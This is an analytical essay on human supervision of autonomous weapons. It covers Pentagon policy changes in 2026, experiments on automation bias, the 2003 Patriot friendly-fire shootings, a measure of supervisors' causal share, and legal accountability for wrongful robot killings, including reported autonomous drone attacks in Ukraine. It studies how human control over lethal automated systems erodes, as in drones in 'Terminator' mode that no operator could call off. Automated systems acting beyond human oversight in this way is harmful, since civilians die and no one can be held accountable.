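A supervisor with a third of a second to decide is only nominally in the loop, and one with more time may still defer to the machine because of automation bias. But a standard that uses the word "appropriate" without setting a minimum time or amount of information is hard to fail. Inspectors could measure compliance if the standard required a test showing that supervisors get, say, three seconds to judge each request.

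### The January memo and the April doctrine

Sources disagree about whether the rule on human judgement survived January 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) contends that a Pentagon memo on AI issued that month "apparently removed" it. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) is more cautious. It says that what seems to be the same order made AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models and implied that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints.

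The rule probably stayed in force at least until the summer. The Arms Control Association still treated it as established policy in its July issue, as did a Bloomberg report of June 2026 carried by NDTV. In the same month, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, which suggests that the January memo had not replaced it. A memo can omit one of a directive's requirements, or give speed a higher priority, without repealing the directive. But officials who read the memo as their new priority might apply the rule less strictly.

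The memo had a practical effect in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company whose models the Pentagon used on classified networks. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Human Rights Watch, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded on 27 February by directing that the company be designated a "supply chain risk". Bloomberg reported that Anthropic believed the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and wanted people to make the final decision to use force.

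In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for choosing what to attack. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and predicts a move to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and leaves commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of operations.

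When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing the present and the doctrine looks ahead, so the reply does not strictly contradict the doctrine. But the official did not define "critical", so it is unclear whether a warning shot would count.

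The doctrine also uses "in the loop" in a different sense, to mean that a person initiates the action. In the other sense, a checkpoint robot that initiates the action itself but asks permission to fire still has a human in the loop. "Human monitoring" could describe that robot or one that fires unless someone stops it. The passages that Bloomberg quoted do not specify what happens if the person monitoring stays silent, so they do not settle which is meant.

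### The order to revise the directive

Trump's order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. As of early December 2026, no revised version appears to be public, but one may exist, since the targeting doctrine was in force for about two months before the press reported it.

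The memorandum suggests what a revision might contain. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". A human on the loop would meet that definition, and so might an operator who could correct the system only after its first mistake. The memorandum holds commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties but does not mention human judgement over the use of force.

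Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a rapid update if the revision shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgement (Gallego, 2026). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favoured updating the directive's definitions, arguing that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

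The Senate Armed Services Committee completed its draft of the defence act for the 2027 fiscal year on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would keep the phrase about appropriate human judgement and specify more of what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses.

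These provisions would make it much easier to investigate a shooting at a checkpoint. But the draft, as the Arms Control Association describes it, calls for a means of intervention without specifying how much time the operator must have to use it. A robot with a stop button might satisfy the wording even if it gave its supervisor only 2.8 seconds' notice.

The Pentagon is preparing to use many more robots. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials have approved the command's mission and want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly. If the number of robots grows faster than the number of trained supervisors,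 the Pentagon will have to give each supervisor more robots or let the robots do more without approval.

### South Korea and Israel

Israel's turrets on the Gaza fence and the sentry gun made by the South Korean company Samsung both keep a person in the loop for the shot, but they leave that person different amounts of work. A soldier operating an Israeli turret has to aim it, and so has at least looked at the target. The Samsung gun picks out targets itself, so its operator could approve one after barely a glance.

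A weapon's design does not show what its government would allow in later weapons. According to the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, both countries were investing heavily in military AI in 2023. They had also consistently resisted calls to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, as had the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and several others.

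## Whether supervisors catch the machine's errors

A supervisor who has enough time to judge a robot's request can still get it wrong. Automation bias leads a supervisor to follow the machine's advice despite contrary evidence, for instance by approving fire on a car that the video shows braking. A supervisor who loses vigilance stops watching and misses the request or the car. Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, leads a supervisor to reject correct advice.

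| Failure | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Follows bad advice to fire | Approves, and an innocent driver dies | Does not press stop, and an innocent driver dies |
| Stops watching | Robot holds its fire, whoever is driving | Robot fires, whoever is driving |
| Rejects good advice to fire | Refuses, and an attacker may reach the barrier | Presses stop, and an attacker may reach the barrier |

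Rejecting the machine's advice can also kill innocent people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement. Teaching supervisors to distrust the machine may therefore lead them to accept fewer of its errors but reject more of its correct advice.

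### Experiments on following bad advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot, which had introduced itself as fallible, disagreed in a random half of the rounds.

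| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision on whether to fire | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people changed their identification 67.9 per cent of the time with a talkative humanoid and 65.1 per cent of the time with a plain machine that gave its answer in a text box. People's confidence in their first answer mattered more. In the laboratory, those who changed their answer had rated that confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept it.

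The participants had some reason to defer. The online participants thought the robot was better at the task than they were, and nobody learned who had been right. If their errors were unrelated, someone who is right 72 per cent of the time would expect a robot that is right 90 per cent of the time to disagree with them in about four rounds out of 12. This robot disagreed in six, and few people would notice the difference. The experiment therefore shows how readily people defer to an adviser whose record they cannot check. This is a weaker finding than if they had kept trusting an adviser they had seen fail.

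A checkpoint supervisor would often be in the same position, because nobody finds out whether a driver who turned back was hostile. In other ways the set-up is far from a real engagement. The participants were students and internet users, and they could take as long as they liked over the final image. The task also tested memory, whereas a supervisor watching live video can look again.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) used a task closer to military work and a much larger sample, of about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice said to come from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

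People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. That figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so it is not comparable with Holbrook's. It also includes both good and bad changes, so it measures the adviser's influence, not automation bias alone. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an algorithm's advice was highest, at 25 per cent, among people with a little background in AI, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least and 16 per cent for those with the most.

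Kahn and her co-authors gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. For trials with wrong advice alone, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

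Military training is a plausible reason for the gap, but the comparison does not prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

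According to the same paper, cadets and civilians rejected good advice about equally often, in 44 and 45 per cent of trials. Those figures are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say their sample contains only trials in which the algorithm contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, with an algorithm's advice in four of the nine conditions, which would produce about 524 trials whether or not the advice contradicted the first answer. The paper reports 516, so the sample seems to include rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the correct advice and had nothing to change. The same overcount would make the rates for following bad advice too low, because people who had already given the wrong answer could not switch to it.

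*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) describes the study closest to a working team. For three months, 62 American cadets worked in a command-and-control simulation, 41 with a humanoid robot as adviser and 21 with a person. Each cadet then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The adviser first recommended the option that minimised total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. In response, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a person changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

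The robot was about as persuasive as the person, and the cadets' final choices depended heavily on which advice came last. But every cadet heard the same advice in the same order, and no control group answered three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. The options were also graded by casualties rather than by force, and none of them was a factual mistake, so the cadets had no error to catch.

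### Waiting for a rare request

All these experiments required people to make a decision every few seconds or minutes, so they cannot measure loss of vigilance. Kahn and her co-authors acknowledge that they could not test for errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

At the invented rates used earlier, 385 of every million cars at the checkpoint set off the detector and ignore two warnings. If 1,000 cars use the road each day, the robot requests permission to use deadly force about once every two and a half days, and a request involves a real attacker about once every 12 days. The supervisor therefore receives no requests on most shifts and has three seconds to judge each one that comes.

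A better machine could make this worse, because its requests would be rarer and more often right. Kahn and her co-authors cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with the US Army, drew a similar lesson from more than 35 years of work on the Patriot air defence system. He wrote, as quoted by Breaking Defense, that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew becomes "a de facto fully automated system".

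### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft had just begun its descent. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry's findings.

Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. Patriot also sent an identification signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

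Several faults combined to produce that picture. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's equipment for answering the identification signal had failed, probably from a loss of power, and the crew had no cockpit warning. A second, unencrypted signal might have identified the aircraft, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew reached their headquarters through a neighbouring unit's radio and could not see the wider air traffic.

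The inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement, but it listed those rules among the causes, along with firing doctrine and training. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation also concluded that the crew had acted within the rules, and found no negligence.

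In early April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. More people were involved this time. Operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). If they were looking at similar radar data, their agreement added little evidence that they were right.

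The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, 11 times the 5.5 seconds the checkpoint supervisor needs, and still made the wrong decision. Automation bias in the strict sense explains only part of the error, because it requires evidence against the machine's advice, and the crew had almost none. Their training had taught them to trust the machine's label, which a longer wait would probably have corrected.

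The British inquiry's reviewer recommended that every aircraft test its identification equipment with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of failure. By May 2004 the ministry was carrying out the recommendations. Hawley led the US Army's internal efforts to make Patriot operators more vigilant (Hawley, 2017).

SpaceNews reports that a Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the panel called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it had never attracted enough support for a "robust fix". But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already had the final say on whether to fire. More authority would not have helped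 them without information that the software lacked.

### Measuring the supervisor's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure how much a person adds to such decisions. The human's share is the part of the uncertainty about the outcome that the machine's information does not already settle:

share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

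Z is the outcome, which at the checkpoint is whether the robot fires or holds. Y is what the machine reports or recommends. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains once Y is known. The share is 0 if the machine's advice always predicts the outcome and 1 if the advice doesn't help predict it.

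Suppose the robot recommends firing at 500 of 1,000 cars and holding fire for the other 500. The supervisor agrees every time the robot recommends holding fire, and approves 495 of the 500 requests to fire.

1. The robot fires in 49.5 per cent of all cases, so H(Z) is almost exactly 1 bit.
2. When the robot recommends holding fire, the outcome is certain and the entropy is 0.
3. When it recommends firing, the supervisor approves 99 per cent of the time. The entropy is −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01, or about 0.08 bits.
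4. Half the cases are of each kind, so H(Z | Y) is half of 0.08, or 0.04 bits.
5. The supervisor's share is 0.04 ÷ 1, or 4 per cent.

| Requests to fire that the supervisor approves | Supervisor's share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 4% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 50% | 62% |

The result depends on which cases are counted. If only the 500 requests to fire are counted, the robot's advice never varies and so predicts nothing, and the supervisor who approves 99 per cent of them gets a share of 100 per cent. If every car on the road is counted, with 385 requests per million cars, even a supervisor who refuses half the requests gets only about 15 per cent, because the robot's advice determines the outcome in almost every case. A government that set a minimum share would have to specify which cases count.

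A high share also does not prove good judgement. A supervisor who decided every request to fire by tossing a coin would get the 62 per cent in the table. A low share can be reasonable, because people who follow a much better machine are making good use of it. Douer and Meyer calculate the share for a fully rational person who knows exactly how good the machine is. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person in telling targets from harmless objects, the person's share falls below 20 per cent, and at three times it is close to zero.

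Because the model ignores time, it can assign the same share to a human in the loop and a human on the loop. In practice, a supervisor on the loop who gets only 2.8 seconds' notice has no share, however skilled, because the order to stop arrives too late. The measure also covers only causal influence, not whether a supervisor deserves blame.

The most useful result for a checkpoint is that people contribute most when they have information the machine lacks or can judge the situation better. A supervisor who can hear the guards, or who knows that a wedding party is coming down the road, may catch an error that the robot could not, while one who sees only the robot's camera feed and its assessment has little to add.

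### Remedies and what they cost in time

Without any remedy, the robot has to request approval for deadly force when the car is 215 metres away. The table uses invented delays to show how much earlier the request must come if a remedy slows the supervisor.

| Remedy | Added time | Distance the car covers | Latest point for the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training beforehand | 0 s | 0 m | 215 m |
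| Reading how certain the robot is | 1 s | 25 m | 240 m |
| Judging alone, then again with the robot's advice | 3 s | 74 m | 289 m |
| Compulsory delay before approval | 5 s | 123 m | 338 m |

At 289 metres the robot has not yet turned on its warning light. At 338 metres the car has been in view for 1.3 seconds, and the driver has not had time to react even to the first hail.

A general warning that the machine could be wrong seems to do little, since Holbrook's participants deferred to a robot that had given them one. More specific information may help people who know how to use it. West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). The comparable civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7 against 11.4 per cent). Supervisors can learn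 a system's test record before a shift, which takes no time at the barrier. Reading a live probability for each car does take time, and the probability may depend on guesses about how common attackers are.

Holbrook's participants and those in the aircraft studies gave their own answer before seeing the advice, and many still abandoned it. No group saw the advice first, so the experiments cannot show whether answering first helped. A supervisor could save the three seconds by forming a view while the robot is still hailing the driver, but would then have to do so for every car the robot hails.

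Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which measures that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals, which is very different from supervising a checkpoint. The Tornado case is more relevant, because a forced delay before firing would probably have let the software correct itself. But if the symbol had been a real missile, the same delay might have killed the Patriot crew. At the checkpoint, a five-second delay is realistic only if the commander gains time in some other way, such as posting an expendable robot 300 metres up the road, which adds 12 seconds.

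Training takes no time during an engagement, and the West Point results are encouraging, but it may not be enough. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most easily swayed. If their limited knowledge was the cause, a short course could even do harm.

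What the training covers probably matters more than its length. Patriot crews needed practice with false alarms and with the weapons that Iraq actually had. Checkpoint supervisors would need practice with drivers who brake late, do not hear the hail or have no brakes. Commanders could also send occasional test requests during quiet shifts to keep supervisors alert. But a supervisor who mistakes a real request for a test may approve it carelessly, so commanders should try the practice out before introducing it.

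A commander can also reduce the number of errors that reach the supervisor. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) lists three kinds of control: human supervision, limits on what the weapon may do, and limits on the surroundings in which it operates. At the checkpoint, the two limits could mean a robot that cannot fire at a braking car and concrete blocks that make every driver slow down. The British inquiry wanted Patriot's criteria to be based on the known Iraqi threat. Narrower criteria might have kept the missile symbol off the crew's screen.

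## Who answers in law when the wrong person is killed

American investigators found that the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had followed their rules of engagement and had not been negligent. Such a finding makes it hard to punish the crew, but it does not settle whether a state owes the dead men's families anything, or whether the people who trained the crew and chose the software's criteria did their jobs properly. Accountability means having to explain an act and face consequences for it. Lawyers can pursue it by several routes, and the consequences range from prison to a reprimand or a payment.

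Suppose the checkpoint robot shoots the driver at the 80-metre line, and he turns out to be a commuter who was looking at his phone. The shot could have come about in three ways:

- **Approved shot:** the robot asked for permission when the car was 215 metres away, and the supervisor gave it.
- **Unstopped shot:** at 215 metres the robot announced that it would fire at 80 metres, and the supervisor did not press stop.
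- **Unwatched shot:** the commander had set the robot to fire by itself, and no supervisor was on duty.

### The state

A state is responsible under international law when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Attribution is easy in all three cases, because soldiers act for the state when they switch on a robot. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may owe compensation for violations, even if no guilty individual has been identified.

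A breach is harder to prove, because killing a civilian by mistake does not always violate the law of war. Attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is military. If they do so and are still wrong, the attack may be lawful. If a supervisor approved the shot, judges would ask what the supervisor could see and whether the supervisor used the time available. If no one was watching, nobody had checked this driver, so judges would have to examine the commander's preparations, such as the test results and the decision to leave the robot unsupervised.

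Families can rarely sue a foreign state in any court over a combat death, so they usually depend on their government to take up the claim. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed, without admitting liability. The families of people killed at checkpoints in Iraq could expect far less, normally a condolence payment of up to $2,500 from American commanders, also without any admission of fault.

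European human rights law offers a more direct route. In April 2004 a Dutch lieutenant fired 28 rounds at a car that had driven through a checkpoint in southern Iraq, and a passenger, Azhar Sabah Jaloud, died. His father took the Netherlands to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Jaloud v. the Netherlands* (2014), the court held the Netherlands answerable because its troops had exercised authority over people passing through the checkpoint. It ruled that the Netherlands had failed to investigate the shooting properly and awarded the father €25,000, but it did not decide whether the shooting was lawful. An army that posts a robot at a checkpoint presumably exercises the same authority over drivers, so a family could bring a similar claim whether or not anyone was supervising the robot.

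### The supervisor

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally. For most crimes under the statute, the accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. An honest mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the required intent, even if a more careful person would not have made it. A supervisor who approved the shot believing the driver was a bomber would therefore have a defence, but one who saw that the driver was harmless and approved it anyway would not.

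National law often reaches further. Many countries treat a grossly careless killing as manslaughter, and American military law also has an offence of negligent homicide, which requires only ordinary carelessness. A prosecutor could bring such a charge against a supervisor who approved fire without looking at the video. But a supervisor who had three seconds, looked, and made a mistake other trained people would have made is unlikely to be guilty of any offence.

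Convicting a supervisor for failing to stop a shot takes more, because the prosecutor must normally show that the supervisor had a legal duty to step in, was able to do so, and had the state of mind that the offence requires. If the robot had announced the shot only at 150 metres, an order to stop would have arrived too late, so even a supervisor who judged the case properly could not have prevented the death. For the supervisor's criminal liability, this is close to having nobody on duty. The position is different if the supervisor had wandered away from the screen, because the carelessness then began before the car appeared.

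### The commander

A commander can be guilty of a crime committed through a machine, just as someone who plants a bomb can be guilty of murder. The difficulty is again intent, because the commander did not know this driver would come along.

Test results could supply some of that knowledge. At the invented rates used earlier, a robot that fired at every car that ignored two warnings would hit an innocent person's car about every three days on a road with 1,000 cars a day. A commander who saw that figure and still let the robot fire on its own could hardly deny knowing that innocent people would die. A prosecutor could argue that the deaths were bound to happen in the ordinary course of events, even though nobody could have named the victims in advance. Whether this would count as intentionally attacking civilians is unsettled, because the commander would still have wanted to hit only attackers.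 The argument would fail if the tests had shown a rate of one wrongful shooting in ten million cars, or one in 27 years on the same road.

This leaves a commander who never asked for tests in a better position than one who read them. Command responsibility partly corrects for such ignorance, because it covers what a commander should have known. For a military commander under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor has to prove that:

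1. forces under the commander's authority committed a crime;
2. the commander had effective control over them, meaning a real ability to prevent the crime or punish it;
3. the commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing the crime or about to;
4. the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime or to refer it to the authorities;
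5. the crime resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

A robot fits some of these conditions well. A commander can change its rules or switch it off, which is more control than anyone has over a soldier. But a robot cannot commit a crime because it has no criminal intent, so the case fails on the first condition, which requires a crime by a subordinate. Punishing the robot would also be meaningless.

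The same obstacle arises when a human subordinate makes an honest mistake. If the supervisor approved the shot believing the driver was a bomber, the supervisor committed no war crime, and the commander cannot be responsible for one. But soldiers sometimes kill civilians deliberately, and the doctrine then applies to their commanders. It would never apply when a robot acts alone, unless lawmakers rewrote it to cover machines.

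Prosecutors can still charge commanders for their own decisions, and the case gets stronger after the first death. Suppose an inquiry finds that the robot shot a driver who could not see its warning light, and the commander returns it to duty under the same rules. If it kills another driver in the same way, the commander can no longer claim that nobody could have foreseen the death.

### Discipline inside the force

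Military discipline has a lower threshold than a war-crimes trial. Under American military law, a service member who neglects a duty can be guilty of dereliction even if nobody meant any harm. That could apply to a supervisor who left the screen, a technician who loaded last month's rules or a commander who ignored a failed test. A superior can also issue a reprimand or remove someone from a post without a trial.

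In October 2015, an American gunship fired on a trauma centre run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military's investigation found violations of the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but concluded that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital. The Pentagon therefore did not treat the attack as a war crime. It disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, and brought no criminal charges.

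When a checkpoint robot wrongly kills a driver, discipline is probably the most likely consequence, because the force operating the robot can discipline people for mistakes they made long before the car appeared. But that same force decides whether to discipline anyone, and the driver's family has no say in the decision.

### The maker

A claim against the maker normally depends on showing that a defect in the robot caused the death. A radar that failed to register a braking car would be a plausible defect. If the radar worked and the driver met the conditions for deadly force, the fault may lie in the rules, which the army wrote. The maker could also argue that the supervisor's approval was the real cause.

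American law adds more obstacles. The Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Boyle v. United Technologies* lets a military contractor escape liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Families of the people killed by the Vincennes also sued companies that helped build its Aegis system. An appeals court dismissed the case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), partly because the law imposes no duty of care towards people a force fires at in combat. A lawsuit over an innocent driver whom a robot mistook for an attacker would face the same argument.

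### The three shots compared

| | Approved shot | Unstopped shot | Unwatched shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew about this car | Supervisor | Supervisor, if watching | Nobody |
| Who could have prevented the shot once the car appeared | Supervisor, by refusing | Supervisor, if an order to stop could arrive in time | Nobody |
| State responsibility | Open if the state breached an obligation | Same | Same |
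| Charge against the supervisor | Open if the supervisor knew the driver was harmless, or was careless enough for a national offence | Also needs a duty and a real chance to stop the shot | No supervisor to charge |
| Charge against the commander for setting up the robot | Open if the commander had the necessary intent or knowledge, or was careless enough for a national offence | Same | Same |
| Command responsibility | Only if the supervisor or another subordinate committed a crime | Same | Closed unless some other subordinate committed a crime |
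| Military discipline | Supervisor, commander, technicians | Same | Commander, technicians |
| Claim against the maker | Open if a defect caused the death, but approval complicates the claim | Open if a defect caused the death | Same |

State responsibility, military discipline, a claim against the maker and a charge against the commander for his or her own decisions remain possible in all three cases, though each has conditions that the facts may not meet. If no one was supervising the robot, the important evidence also comes from the days or weeks before the shooting, when people tested it, wrote its rules and decided to let it operate unsupervised.

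### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist reported that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers while out of contact with any operator. Its source was Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, founder of the drone maker Aero Center, who spoke at a press event organised by a Ukrainian embassy. He said the test took place about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, according to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian news report based on New Scientist's account. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode in which they searched a set area and attacked whatever their software recognised. The operators saw no video and could not intervene.

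Afterwards the unit sent piloted drones to inspect the area. Kokhanovskyy described the result as a couple of soldiers and one truck. Nobody had recorded the attacks, so the unit inferred from what it found that the autonomous drones had killed the men. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* adds that Kokhanovskyy did not oversee the test, and 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* notes that nobody has published video or other direct evidence. The story therefore rests on a manufacturer's second-hand account, which is plausible but does not establish how many people died or what killed them.

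Even if the account is accurate, the deaths were not necessarily unlawful, because enemy soldiers are lawful targets. But Kokhanovskyy described a mode in which everything found in the area would die. A drone that attacks everyone it recognises may kill someone who is wounded or trying to surrender, and the operators could not have called it off. It is unknown whether any such person was in the area.

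Military discipline is the more obvious route in this case. According to Glavcom, Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. If that rule applied at the time and the unit had no exemption, the people who ordered the test broke it. The news reports do not describe an exemption, an inquiry or any punishment. Kokhanovskyy said the government and manufacturers were discussing whether to relax the restrictions.

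### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. It hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded, killing three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times published an investigation of the attack in August. Other outlets summarised it, including The Insider in *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

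The deaths seem undisputed, but the claim that software chose the target comes mainly from Ukrainian officers and from specialists who examined wreckage. They concluded that Russian operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station and that its software then looked for an object to hit, probably a propane tank. They found no antennas for remote control, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that this alone would not prove that software chose the target, because such a drone could be following a programmed route.

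The better evidence is a computing module whose contents the specialists could read. It held pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the system had learned to recognise and attack. It is unclear whether anyone recovered the software that was flying the drone on 6 July. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) places such a module "inside the wreckage", but The Insider reports that the modules came from other Russian drones, and Rzeczpospolita says its reporters saw them in two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. The American company Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the module was its Jetson Orin, a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars, but this does not establish what the software did.

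Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said the attack would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, "if the findings are confirmed". Rzeczpospolita includes that condition, but The Insider leaves it out.

In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) uses the case to argue that existing law depends too heavily on individual intent. He asks who intended the three deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He writes that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander whose machine kills unpredictably and unobserved is unlikely to be prosecuted.

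That is a serious problem when nobody can foresee what a machine will attack, but Zaporizhzhia is a weaker example of it than it looks. The Rome Statute also makes it a war crime to intentionally attack civilian objects, even if nobody intended a death. If the operators knowingly sent the drone to destroy part of a civilian petrol station, they intended such an attack, whichever tank the software picked and even though the drone failed to clear a building. That charge depends more on the choice of the petrol station than on the drone's autonomy. The operators might answer that the station was a military target because it supplied Russia's enemy with fuel, which investigators would have to check.

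No report of the attack mentions a prosecution. The International Criminal Court has jurisdiction over war crimes in Ukraine, but investigators would have to identify the people who launched the drone and get them into custody. A claim against the Russian state does not need a named suspect, but the European Court of Human Rights cannot hear one over this attack because Russia ceased to be bound by the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022. The families could apply to the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023, but the register records claims and cannot pay them. A claim against Nvidia looks weak. The company denies selling the modules in Russia and says it cannot track what resellers do with them, and nothing suggests that this module was defective.

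### What an inquiry needs

After a shooting at the checkpoint, investigators would have to reconstruct about 15 seconds in which a driver, a robot and a supervisor were reacting to one another. Witnesses cannot do that reliably, so the robot and the supervisor's station have to keep records.

| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Video, sound and radar readings | Whether the driver was braking, and whether he could have seen or heard the warnings |
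| Version of the rules and software | Which conditions for deadly force applied, and who had last changed them |
| Alerts | When the request reached the supervisor's screen and what it showed |
| Human inputs | Who approved, refused or tried to stop the shot, and when |
| State of the radio link | Whether an approval or an order to stop reached the robot |
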